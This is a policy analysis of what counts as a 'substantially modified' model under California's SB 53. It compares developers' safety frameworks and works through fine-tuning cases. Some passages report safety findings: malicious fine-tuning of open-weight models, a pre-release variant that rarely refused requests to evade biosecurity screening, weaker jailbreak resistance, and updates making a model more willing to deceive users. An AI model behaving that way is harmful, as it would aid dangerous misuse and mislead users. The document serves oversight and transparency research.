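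Critics at the time focused on who had modified the model. *More on SB 53*, a post by an opponent of the bill in the newsletter Out of Control, warned that a developer might owe a new report when someone else altered its model, and proposed a sentence to rule this out. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made a similar request. The legislature added no such sentence, but the final text probably doesn't need one, because the duty falls on a frontier developer that is itself deploying the modified version. A company that releases an open model has already deployed it, and someone else's later changes aren't a new deployment by that company.

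### Whether a developer's own criterion settles the matter

Under section 22757.12(a)(6), a large developer's framework must describe how it "determines" when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosures under subdivision (c). This could mean that the developer's published criterion is conclusive, so a modification is substantial only if the criterion covers it. It could also mean that the developer only has to disclose its criterion, and a court may still decide that the criterion is wrong.

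One argument for treating the developer's determination as conclusive is that "determines" often means "decides", and SB 53 doesn't assign the decision to anyone else. Even the rulemaking power that the July bill gave the Attorney General covered only the definition of a large developer. The findings also refer to using industry expertise, and a developer knows far more about its own updates than a court does. Finally, if a company publishes a clear criterion and follows it, penalizing it for failing to guess a different meaning of an undefined phrase would seem unfair.

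The disclosure-only reading is stronger, mainly because of the rest of the section. "Determines" can also mean "finds out", as when a doctor determines whether a patient has a fever. The words "require disclosures pursuant to subdivision (c)" place the requirement in subdivision (c), and the release rule there doesn't mention the developer's criterion. Elsewhere in that subdivision, the legislature did refer to the framework when it required a large developer to summarise the risk assessments it conducted "pursuant to" that document. It could likewise have written "substantially modified, as determined under its framework".

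The statute also has no provision protecting a developer that follows its own criterion for substantial modification, although it expressly gives legal effect to developers' choices elsewhere. A large developer may send Cal OES its summaries of internal risks on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies, and a developer that puts the required information in a system card is "deemed in compliance".

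Smaller frontier developers must issue a report for a substantially modified model, but they write no framework. If "substantially modified" meant whatever a developer's framework provided, it would have no meaning for them. The legislature must have thought they could apply the words directly. SB 53 also protects certain employees of any frontier developer who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation. An employee of a smaller developer could hardly judge whether a missing report was a violation if the words had no meaning of their own.

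The statute's text is hard to reconcile with a reading that a large developer might argue for, in which "substantially modified" has its ordinary meaning for smaller companies and a meaning set by the framework for large ones. Subdivision (c)(1) imposes the basic duty on every "frontier developer" in a single sentence, so the phrase would have to mean two different things in the same place. The drafting history gives this reading some support, since the legislature added smaller developers late and may not have noticed the problem. But courts apply the act as passed, including the consequences of late amendments.

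The findings also call for "standardized, and objective reporting". Reporting can't be fully consistent when companies use different criteria, but it would be much less consistent if each company's criteria were conclusive. A developer could then write that only models trained from scratch require a report, which would remove the requirement for substantially modified models.

The developer's criterion therefore probably isn't conclusive, but a court would likely give weight to a reasonable one that the developer wrote before the release in dispute, because (a)(6) shows that the legislature expected developers to make the first judgement. The criterion can also bind the developer, which must comply with its own framework. Suppose a company commits in its framework to publish a report whenever an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by 10 points or more. If an update raises the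 score by 12 points and the company publishes nothing, it has broken its framework, even if a court would have considered the change minor. But a company with a very loose criterion can follow its framework exactly and still violate subdivision (c).

### Guidance and court rulings

General searches found no official guidance or court ruling on either term. A legal summary in the National Law Review tells developers to publish a report for any "new or substantially modified frontier model", which restates the rule without explaining it. Cal OES can issue regulations under SB 53, but only to let developers report safety incidents under equivalent federal rules.

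A court could reach the question if the Attorney General sued a large developer over a missing transparency report. It could also come up if a company punished a covered employee for reporting that an update lacked one. The court might then have to decide whether the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the update needed a report. That would be easier to show than that the company broke the law, so a ruling for the employee might leave the meaning of "substantially modified" open.

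## How do developers say they decide?

Section 22757.12(a)(6), as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires a large frontier developer's framework to explain how the developer decides that a modified model needs a transparency report. The framework must also cover how the developer revisits and updates it, "including any criteria that trigger updates".

Developers have written more clearly about updating their frameworks than about modified models. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits OpenAI to a review at least every 12 months, names the staff who can propose changes, and lists what the review will consider, such as new laws and new capabilities. It is much vaguer about what happens when a model changes.

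Subdivision (a), as Public.Law reproduces it, requires only the developer's approach, so a general description without numbers would probably satisfy it. A single sentence could be enough, such as "We publish a new report whenever an update considerably improves a model's abilities or weakens its safeguards." But the description has to cover when the developer publishes, not just when it retests a modified model.

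### Google's two-part test

Google's wording is the closest to the statute's. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) centres on "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For example, a model reaches the cyberattack level when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. For some risks, Google also sets lower "Tracked Capability Levels", which mark significant but less than severe harm. Before first releasing a new frontier model externally, Google runs a "critical capability assessment", a full examination of how close the model is to these levels.

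For later versions, Google determines whether it has made "a substantial modification" and needs to repeat the full assessment. Two conditions must both hold:

- **Capability:** the model has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance".
- **Risk:** Google believes the gain "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

Google runs "material capability change assessments". After a round of post-training, it compares the resulting checkpoints with the last one that went through a full assessment. It considers the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. Google may also run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities, including automated ones, to judge whether a gain affects the earlier conclusion about risk. A gain would do so if, for example, the new version reached a critical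 level that the previous one hadn't.

Comparing each version with the last fully assessed one is a good choice because it catches small gains that add up. If five updates each raise a model's score on a hacking test by 3 points, none looks like much of an improvement on the version before it, but the fifth scores 15 points higher than the version Google last assessed. The method's one weakness as a guide to disclosure is that the last version Google assessed may not be the last one it reported on publicly. If Google fully assessed an intermediate checkpoint and published nothing, it would compare later versions with that checkpoint, and the public's information would fall further behind.

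In version 3.1, Google also added a glossary that counts checkpoints and versions as one model when most of their basic abilities come from a single "foundational training run". Under this rule, a company could put an old base model through months of reinforcement learning, sell the result under a new number and still call it the same model.

Whether a model is called new or substantially modified shouldn't matter under SB 53, because both need the same report. The distinction matters a good deal under Google's framework, because a new model gets a full assessment before its first general release, while a later version gets one only if both conditions hold. Google therefore has more room to skip a full assessment of a heavily retrained model than of one trained from scratch, even if the two are equally capable.

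Google doesn't identify this document as its SB 53 framework. The only reference to the law is a footnote linking to Anthropic's page about Anthropic's compliance. The passage on disclosures says that Google aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it doesn't mention a public report at release. The words "substantial modification" may well come from SB 53, but AB 2013 uses them too. SB 53 doesn't require a framework to be labeled as such, so Google could still use this document to comply. A reader would then have to infer that any version needing a new full assessment also gets a new transparency report.

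Google's definition of a frontier model also covers different models than SB 53's does. It depends partly on whether a model's general capabilities are near or above those of Google's other models, and it sets no computation threshold. A model trained with 2×10^26 operations remains a frontier model under SB 53 even after newer Google models overtake it, but it might no longer meet Google's definition. Google says it may apply its change assessments to models that are not on the frontier, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

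A smaller mismatch concerns early access. Google may skip the full assessment for "low-risk external deployments", such as a release to a few trusted testers, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. SB 53 also exempts a release whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. But Google's glossary describes low-risk deployments as small, private releases to particular outside groups, whatever their purpose. If ten companies got early access to use a model in their ordinary business, Google could treat the release as low-risk, while SB 53 would require a report.

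### What Google's test leaves out

The test leaves out updates that weaken a model's safeguards without making it more capable. Google places the test within its "inherent risk assessment", which covers what a model could contribute to harm without appropriate mitigations. Light fine-tuning that makes a model refuse fewer requests about weapons would therefore not meet the capability condition, so Google would not have to count it as a substantial modification.

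Google could catch the change through its other procedures. It may revise its assessment of the remaining risk after monitoring a model in use, and it sends an internal governance body any material updates to a safety case (a structured argument that severe risks are under control). These steps lead to internal review but don't make the change a substantial modification.

An update that changes only a model's tendencies, such as making it more willing to deceive its users but no better at it, also fails to meet the capability condition. Google considers such tendencies when it judges the risk that remains after safeguards, but they are not part of its test for a modified version.

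Large gains in dangerous skills can also fall outside the test if the model stays below Google's critical levels. Suppose an update raises a model's score on a hacking test from 20% of tasks solved to 45%, and the critical level corresponds to about 70%. The capability condition clearly holds. But Google considers the risk acceptable when a model is below every critical level, because such a model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. That is still true at 45%, so Google could reasonably conclude that its justification stands. The last public report would then describe a model that solved fewer than half as many of the hacking tasks as the model on sale.

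There are reasonable arguments for a test like this. Catastrophic risk is SB 53's main concern, and a company that updates its models often would otherwise publish many reports with almost identical risk summaries. The word "could" also makes the test fairly easy to meet, since Google needn't conclude that the justification has failed. But requiring both conditions makes the test narrower than the most defensible reading of the statute, under which a considerable change in a model's abilities or behaviour is enough. The test also depends on what Google believes, so an outsider who disagreed would have to challenge Google's private judgement about a justification that isn't public either.

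### OpenAI's rule for European models

OpenAI (2026) published its framework on 28 May to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI identifies this document as its "Frontier AI Framework" under the California law. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains its own approach to severe risks and may go further than the law requires.

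OpenAI records its risk assessments in documents it calls Model Reports and equates them with transparency reports under SB 53, a link that is missing from Google's framework. OpenAI's rules for updating a Model Report could therefore also show what it counts as a new or substantially modified model under SB 53, but the main rule covers only models "subject to the EU AI Act". OpenAI will update the report for such a model as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

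These examples cover more than Google's test does. A new use or integration can increase risk without any gain in the model's capabilities, and an incident can reveal a weakness that was already there. If OpenAI had applied the rule to all frontier models, the rule would have covered much of what (a)(6) requires.

The limit may matter less in practice, because OpenAI sells its main products in both Europe and California, so the European rule will often cover a model that SB 53 also covers. But a version released only in the United States would fall outside it. The rule's timing also doesn't fit SB 53, because OpenAI promises to update the report after completing a risk assessment but doesn't promise to do so by the day customers get the new version.

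OpenAI also undertakes to consider every six months whether to update the report for its most capable frontier models. It doesn't repeat the limit to European models here, so this check may apply more widely. It won't consider an update necessary in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
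- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code.

SB 53 has no exception for the last two. Suppose OpenAI substantially modified a model in June and planned to replace it three weeks later. This list would let OpenAI leave the June version without an updated report, but SB 53 would require a report by the day that version went on sale. SB 53 also doesn't exempt a much more capable version just because it is as safe as the old one. Readers would learn from the public report that the developer had reached that conclusion, and on what evidence.

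OpenAI comes closest to answering California's question in its passage on "lighter-touch" evaluations. It says it may run these to determine whether a Model Report needs an update. The occasions may include the release of an updated model or a suspected material change in its risks. The passage is not limited to Europe. OpenAI could argue that the passage satisfies (a)(6) because it describes a procedure in which OpenAI releases an updated model, tests it lightly, and decides from the results whether to report.

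The argument has some force, since SB 53 requires only a description of the developer's approach. But OpenAI says when it might consider whether a change is substantial without saying what result would require a report. The words "may" and "from time to time" also leave it free to skip the evaluation.

### xAI's two versions

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, has published two quite different frameworks. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect. It states that it "complies with" the law and copies the law's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. It gives no criterion for a substantial modification.

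The closest passage lists information that xAI "may publish", including benchmark results shared with "relevant audiences" when there are "new major releases". It neither commits xAI to publishing anything nor distinguishes a major release from a minor one. The statement that the framework complies with SB 53 is therefore hard to accept for (a)(6).

The same document includes xAI's training data disclosure under AB 2013, which gives approximate dates for when training began. The date is September 2024 for Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1, and May 2025 for Grok 4.1. The shared date suggests but doesn't prove that Grok 3 and Grok 4 came from one original training run. If they did, they could count as a single model under a rule like Google's, despite their separate numbers.

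xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective 30 June, says more about modified models but doesn't mention California's law. xAI commits to a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. Between those, it may run smaller evaluations at "trigger points", which may include:

- the release of an updated model
- a serious incident
- uses or integrations that materially increase risk
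- reason to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has materially changed

The evaluations would help xAI decide whether it needs more safeguards or "an evaluation report update". xAI's wording closely resembles OpenAI's from a month earlier, and both companies draw on the European code.

This is an improvement on December, because xAI now connects an updated model with an updated report. But the list has much the same weakness as OpenAI's light-touch evaluations. It names occasions for testing but sets no standard for the result. It also doesn't define the evaluation report. xAI says it will document its results, but it could do so in an internal file.

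xAI is firmer about testing than about publishing. It describes evaluations as a precondition for releasing a model for public use. If it keeps to that, customers won't get an untested version, but they may get one without a new public report.

### Microsoft's one-third rule

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) is the only one of these documents that sets a numerical threshold for retraining. When Microsoft "substantially fine-tunes" its own or another company's model, it runs a "leading indicator assessment", a screening for advanced general skills such as reasoning and software engineering. Fine-tuning counts as substantial if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the base model. For a base model trained with 3×10^26 operations, the threshold is 10^26 operations.

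If another company made the base model and hasn't disclosed its training computation, Microsoft uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3×10^24. For the base model in the example, that is one-thirtieth of the ordinary threshold. The default is a sensible precaution, because without it Microsoft might never know whether it had crossed the threshold.

Microsoft screens every model that is in scope under SB 53, the European Union's AI Act or New York's RAISE Act, however much fine-tuning it has done. Its one-third rule mainly adds models that those laws might not cover, so the rule should not be read as Microsoft's interpretation of "substantially modified". For example, if Microsoft added 5×10^25 operations to its own model of 3×10^26, the increase would be only a sixth, but the company would still screen the model because SB 53 covers it.

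It would work badly as a test for when a new report is required. A developer could retrain the model in the example using nearly 10^26 operations, almost enough to train a separate frontier model, without reaching the threshold.

Microsoft repeats its "deeper capability assessment" after "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile". Its examples include significant fine-tuning that might affect dangerous capabilities and letting people fine-tune the model themselves. Offering fine-tuning doesn't itself change the weights. Microsoft's rule is more useful than Google's capability condition because it can also cover a model that becomes more dangerous without doing better on a benchmark, which Google's condition excludes.

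Microsoft also repeats the screening at least every six months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. All these rules determine when it tests a model. Microsoft promises customers documentation that summarises its evaluation results, but it doesn't connect that promise to when a modified model needs a new transparency report.

### Anthropic, Meta and others

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with SB 53. Anthropic says that this framework, not its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, is its compliance framework under the law.

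Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework are easy to confuse because they overlap and Anthropic has revised the policy several times. Version 3.4 of the voluntary policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It sets rules for the scope and timing of the company's regular risk reports, but a criterion in that policy wouldn't satisfy (a)(6) unless the compliance framework incorporated it.

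Anthropic's public summaries of the compliance framework describe the risks it covers, its capability tiers, its safeguards and its incident response. They don't give a test for modified models, so someone who relies on them won't learn which updates lead to a new report. The full document may contain a test that the summaries leave out.

Anthropic says on its transparency page, updated on 23 July 2026, that it publishes a system card or an addendum "with each new model family release". Taken literally, that covers new families but not later changes within a family, although the word "addendum" suggests that some releases get a supplement to an earlier card. The page describes Anthropic's usual practice and doesn't present it as a test for what counts as a new or substantially modified model under SB 53.

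The same page says that Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. These go further than system cards because they assess threats and safeguards across the company's systems. But if a substantially modified model came out a week after one of these reports, the next might not appear for months, while SB 53 requires a report on or before the release date.

Meta's practice is more informative than Anthropic's summaries. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* explains that the company introduced a series of public Safety & Preparedness Reports with this version. Meta has since published separate reports on two releases that another company might have treated as minor.

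Muse Spark Contemplating is a variant of Meta's Muse Spark model with stronger reasoning. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* explains that the company ran a "targeted subset" of the tests it had used on Muse Spark, choosing those most relevant to the improved reasoning. Meta kept the original safeguards and concluded that the variant remained in its "moderate or lower risk" category. Muse Spark 1.1 scored higher on benchmarks than its predecessor and became available to outside developers with the ability to use tools. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers all three areas of catastrophic risk.

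The report on Contemplating is useful evidence against the complaint that a broad reading of SB 53 would overwhelm developers with work. Meta ran only the tests that the change made relevant, carried over what still applied and published the result. A report on a modified model can therefore take much less work than a report on a new one. And since Meta published even though the variant's risk category was acceptable, readers could see the evidence for that conclusion, which they couldn't do under a rule like Google's. But the two reports don't commit Meta to doing the same for the next update, and a company may publish such reports without believing that SB 53 requires them.

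Amazon and several smaller companies have also published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Amazon, Magic and G42 among nine developers whose policies set capability thresholds. Such thresholds address item (2) of SB 53's list, on identifying dangerous capabilities, but not item (6), on modified models. Some of the companies METR compares may not be large frontier developers, in which case SB 53 doesn't require them to address either item.

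### Why the answers fall short

Reliance on European rules probably explains part of the problem. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft written as if by an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the European code and secondarily on SB 53. Its section on reporting includes a part called "Model report updates". A company that wants one document for both laws has good reason to do the same, because the European code is more detailed.

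Under SB 53, a company must know before customers get a new version whether that release needs a report. Updating a report is a slightly different task, because a company can do it weeks after a model changes. OpenAI and xAI have both adopted language suited to continuing review, but neither turns it into a clear rule for deciding, before release, whether a new version needs a report.

The differences between companies could affect what the public learns about the same change, such as the earlier example of a model retrained in June to be far better at writing software. Google would probably find a substantial modification, because it tracks cyberattacks and automated AI research, and programming skill bears on both. It could still decide otherwise if the model remained well below Google's critical levels. OpenAI would probably update its report if the model was subject to the EU AI Act,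 but for a model sold only in the United States, it says only that it might run a light evaluation. xAI might run a small evaluation. Microsoft would probably repeat its deeper assessment, since programming skill bears on offensive cyber operations. Meta's treatment of Muse Spark 1.1 suggests that it would publish a report.

None of these written tests both defines a substantial modification for every model SB 53 covers and ties that definition to a public report. Google has the clearest definition, and OpenAI has the clearest link to SB 53's reports. Combining the two would reasonably answer (a)(6), but the result would cover weakened safeguards only if it used OpenAI's broader examples in place of Google's capability condition. Courts probably wouldn't have to follow a developer's definition even if it fully answered (a)(6).

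The table compares each company's test, or its practice where that is the better evidence, with what (a)(6) requires.

| Developer and document | Test for a modified model | What follows | Compared with (a)(6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | A capability gain that Google believes could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk | A new full capability assessment | Partial answer: defines the change but doesn't mention SB 53 reports |
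| OpenAI, 28 May 2026 | For models under the EU AI Act, the basis for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined"; more widely, optional light evaluations | An updated Model Report, as appropriate | Partial answer: links to SB 53 reports but sets no clear standard for models outside EU law |
| xAI, 30 December 2025 | None | Nothing specified | No answer, despite claiming to comply with SB 53 |
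| xAI, 30 June 2026 | Four possible trigger points, including the release of an updated model | Optional small evaluations, which may lead to an updated evaluation report | Weak answer: no standard for the result and no promise to publish |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | "Material changes" to the model's risk profile | A new deeper capability assessment | The test governs assessments, not public reports |
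| Anthropic, 19 December 2025 | None in the public summaries | System cards or addenda with new model families, as a general practice | The summaries don't settle the question |
| Meta, version 2 | In practice, reports on a stronger-reasoning variant and on version 1.1 of Muse Spark | A public report, sometimes with only the relevant tests | Good practice, but two reports don't amount to a criterion |

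## Do fine-tuning and other post-training require a new report?

Under the most defensible reading of "substantially modified" in SB 53, post-training requires a new transparency report when it considerably changes what a frontier model can do or how it behaves. The developers' own frameworks don't provide a clearer standard. Some common updates are easy to classify under this reading, but classifying others requires test results that only the developer has.

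Suppose a large frontier developer trained a model with 500 billion weights, using 3×10^26 operations, and published a full report when it put the model on sale. Every later version is also a frontier model. The developer then announces five updates.

| Update | Retraining | Ability or behaviour | Catastrophic risk | New report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small safety fix | Tiny | Changes in one narrow area | Usually falls | No, fairly clearly |
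| Large reinforcement learning run on an old base | Large | Almost always changes considerably | Often rises | Yes, clearly |
| Specialised coding version | Small or moderate | Changes considerably in one field | May rise | Usually yes, but disputable for small gains |
| Compressed or faster version | None to large | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | Disputable |
| Version fine-tuned by a customer | Usually tiny | Varies | Varies | Probably not for each version, but the text is unclear |

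### A small safety fix

Users discover that the model answers some dangerous chemistry questions if they present the questions as exam practice. The developer fine-tunes it on 5,000 examples of correct refusals, averaging 1,000 tokens each. At six operations per weight per token, the fine-tuning takes about 1.5×10^19 operations, or one twenty-millionth of the computation already used on the model. The model becomes safer in one respect and otherwise behaves as before.

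This fix doesn't need a new report under any of the plausible readings. Requiring one would also give developers a reason to delay corrections, because they would have to finish the paperwork before customers got the safer version.

SB 53 has no general exemption for safety improvements, so a change that makes a model safer can still count as a modification. If a safety fix made a model refuse most chemistry questions, the model's behaviour would have changed considerably, and the case for a report would be much stronger. The developer therefore needs to test for side effects before it calls the fix minor.

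### A large reinforcement learning run on an old base

The developer returns to its original base model and trains it with 6×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning in programming, mathematics and long office tasks. The resulting model is far more capable than the version on sale, so the developer needs a new report under almost any reading of the law. It could avoid one only under a strict test of retraining, and not under every such test. The run adds 20% to the computation, which is below Microsoft's one-third threshold but above the fixed threshold in SB 1047.

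The result would need the same report even if the developer argued that it comes from the base model and so isn't a modified version of anything on sale, because it would then be a new model.

The hard case is an expensive training run that barely changes the model's test scores. Under the capability reading, the developer may not have to publish a report. But months of reinforcement learning can also change when a model refuses a request or how long it works without asking for help, so the developer would need evidence about the model's behaviour as well as its scores.

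### A specialised coding version

A developer might spend 10^24 operations fine-tuning a model for software engineering and sell the result as a separate product. The fine-tuned model is much better at programming but no better at law or translation. It usually needs a new report, because a change can be substantial without affecting every ability, and programming skill is directly relevant to cyberattacks, one of the dangers listed in SB 53.

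SB 53 covers only models designed for general output, so the developer might argue that a specialised coding version is no longer a foundation model. That argument is weak if the coding version still answers ordinary questions and people can still adapt it to many tasks. The developer has more room to argue about the size of the gain, because SB 53 sets no numerical threshold. An improvement from 60% to 62% on a programming test probably isn't substantial, but one from 60% to 80% probably is.

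The same reasoning applies to other specialised versions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for the life sciences, includes tests of medicinal chemistry, genomics, virology troubleshooting, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The wider testing is sensible because training in one field can affect abilities in another, and a report that covered only biology would leave readers to assume that nothing else had changed.

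### A compressed or faster version

Whether a faster version of a model needs a new report depends largely on how the developer made it faster. One common technique, quantization, stores each weight with less precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 would shrink the example model from about 1,000 gigabytes to about 250, so it would need fewer chips. Quantization changes nearly every number in the model, but it involves little or no training and is meant to preserve the model's behaviour. If tests confirm that the behaviour hasn't changed, no new report is needed.

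If a developer cuts parts out of a frontier model and retrains the rest, the result is a modified version and may well need a report. A small model trained from scratch to imitate the frontier model is probably a separate model and may fall below the compute threshold.

A compressed version can also be much worse than the original. SB 53 doesn't require a modification to be an improvement, so a large loss of ability arguably counts as a substantial modification. If the model loses ability evenly, the old report would overstate its dangers, which is less harmful than understating them. But a version that kept its knowledge of chemistry and lost some of its tendency to refuse would be more dangerous than the original, despite lower overall scores.

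OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* shows that it can also be hard to choose which earlier model to compare a new one with. OpenAI sells the model as fast and efficient, at half the price of GPT-5.6 Terra. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, it scored 15 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Terra at medium effort, but only about the same as GPT-6 Astra. The natural comparison under SB 53 is with the model the developer modified, which customers may not be able to identify from the name. OpenAI did publish a document, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so it didn't have to defend publishing nothing.

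### A version fine-tuned by a customer

Many developers let customers upload examples and fine-tune a model on the developers' computers. An insurance company might use 2,000 past claims to teach the model its house style. The developer stores the new weights and gives only that company access to them.

Read literally, the release rule could cover this, because a frontier developer is making a modified version of its model available to a third party, the insurer. If the fine-tuning considerably changed the model, the developer would have to publish a report on one customer's private version. A popular fine-tuning service could lead to thousands of such reports.

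The better reading is that the customer has modified a model that the developer had already deployed, so the developer owes no new report. SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify, and its counting rule refers to modifications that "the developer" applies. The report's required contents also support this reading, because they include the model's intended uses, which may be known only to the customer. The customer owes no report either, unless it is itself a frontier developer.

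The answer changes if the developer's own engineers build a special version under a contract, because the developer has then modified the model and chosen to release the result. SB 53 has no exception for a model with a single customer. If the customer supplies the data and the developer designs the training, it is unclear from the text who has modified the model.

Even if individual versions need no reports, the risk from a fine-tuning service belongs in the report on the underlying model. OpenAI took this approach with its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and retrain. It argued in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment should include tests of a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model. A developer could likewise test the worst a customer could do through its service and publish the result once.

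### Does the amount of retraining predict the risk?

Recent evidence suggests that risk does not rise steadily with the amount of retraining, so a developer that used its computation records to decide when to report would often be wrong.

OpenAI tested whether malicious fine-tuning could raise gpt-oss-120b to "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at that level can, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, using its own advanced training tools, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the result did not reach High. The related paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), found that the fine-tuning improved performance, especially in biology, but left the model below OpenAI's o3 on average. On most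 of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level.

Skilled, hostile retraining therefore made this model more capable without moving it into a higher risk category. The result doesn't transfer easily to the strongest models of 2026, many of which count as High before any such retraining. The paper warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

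Much less effort can change a model's refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a set of requests for help evading the screening meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated variants on 6 November. The updated variant tested on these requests refused all of them.

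Whatever OpenAI changed, it took no more than a week. It may not have retrained the model at all, since SecureBio describes the variants as sharing one underlying checkpoint with different safeguard configurations. Any training done in that time would have added very little to the model's total training computation, yet the model went from almost never refusing to always refusing. Customers wouldn't necessarily have seen the difference, because the variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. An equally quick change in the other direction would matter a great deal to a reader of the public report.

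Version numbers are no better as a guide. GPT-6.2 Astra came out eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and its name suggests a modest update. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model the company had released to reach the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), and adjusted its refusals in response. In biology, SecureBio found mixed changes and no distinct step up.

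An update can also improve a model's everyday performance without changing its risk category. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, keeping the names of the July versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares them with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced in ordinary chats. Sol scored 54.0 on a test of professional medical tasks, compared with 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant, and its rate of factual errors was roughly 60% lower. Both new versions kept the July models' risk ratings. They passed OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four biology tests for the High level and on neither of the two tests for the more serious Critical level.

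These figures don't isolate the effect of post-training between July and August, because OpenAI compared the August versions with a different model. None of these studies added retraining in measured steps and recorded the risk after each one, so they can't show how much risk a given amount of computation adds. They do make a fixed computation threshold hard to defend as the only criterion. Developers have good reason to test a model again after a large training run, but the small size of a run doesn't justify skipping the tests.

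Google's framework allows for some of this uncertainty by setting "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. This margin can make small updates between assessments safer, but the public doesn't learn from it that the model has changed.

### What OpenAI published in 2026

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page collects its system cards, addenda and update documents. OpenAI published a document for every release in the sample below, though not always a full system card.

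OpenAI's full system cards mostly accompany new flagship models. They include the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers three models of different sizes, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is a full card for a point release. OpenAI covered some smaller models and later updates in shorter or separate documents, such as *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

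| Release | Document date | Document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | Full system card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 9 July | One full system card for all three |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August versions | 6 August | Separate system card for the update |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Full system card |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, October update | 7 October | Separate update document |
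| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| GPT-6 Luna, later October update | 29 October | Addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 30 October | Addendum |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | Full system card |

The August update is the most useful precedent for SB 53. The names and risk ratings stayed the same, which a developer could have cited as reasons not to publish. OpenAI still published new test results the day it announced the update in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The July versions remained in use in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and in ChatGPT Work, so two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were available at once, which OpenAI distinguished by month.

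OpenAI also documented two updates to GPT-6 Luna in October, about three weeks apart. Reporting on frequent updates is evidently feasible for a company of its size. Meta's separate reports on Muse Spark Contemplating and Muse Spark 1.1 suggest the same, though neither company's record is evidence about Google, xAI or Anthropic.

OpenAI's practice doesn't show what SB 53 requires, because the company may have other reasons to publish. The smaller models in the table could be below the compute threshold, in which case OpenAI published more than the law required.

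### A missing report is not always a breach

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the card didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version. On its own, that gap doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law. To establish a breach of the release rule, the Attorney General would have to show all of the following:

- The model's training used more than 10^26 operations.
- The company was a frontier developer.
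- It made the model available to third parties, and not mainly for development or evaluation.
- The model was new or substantially modified.
- No document published by the release date contained the required information.

The fourth point could settle the question for GPT-5.4 Pro. If Pro had the same weights as GPT-5.4 Thinking and only used more computation on each answer, post-training hadn't modified it. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the first point would settle the question for many of Anthropic's 2026 models.

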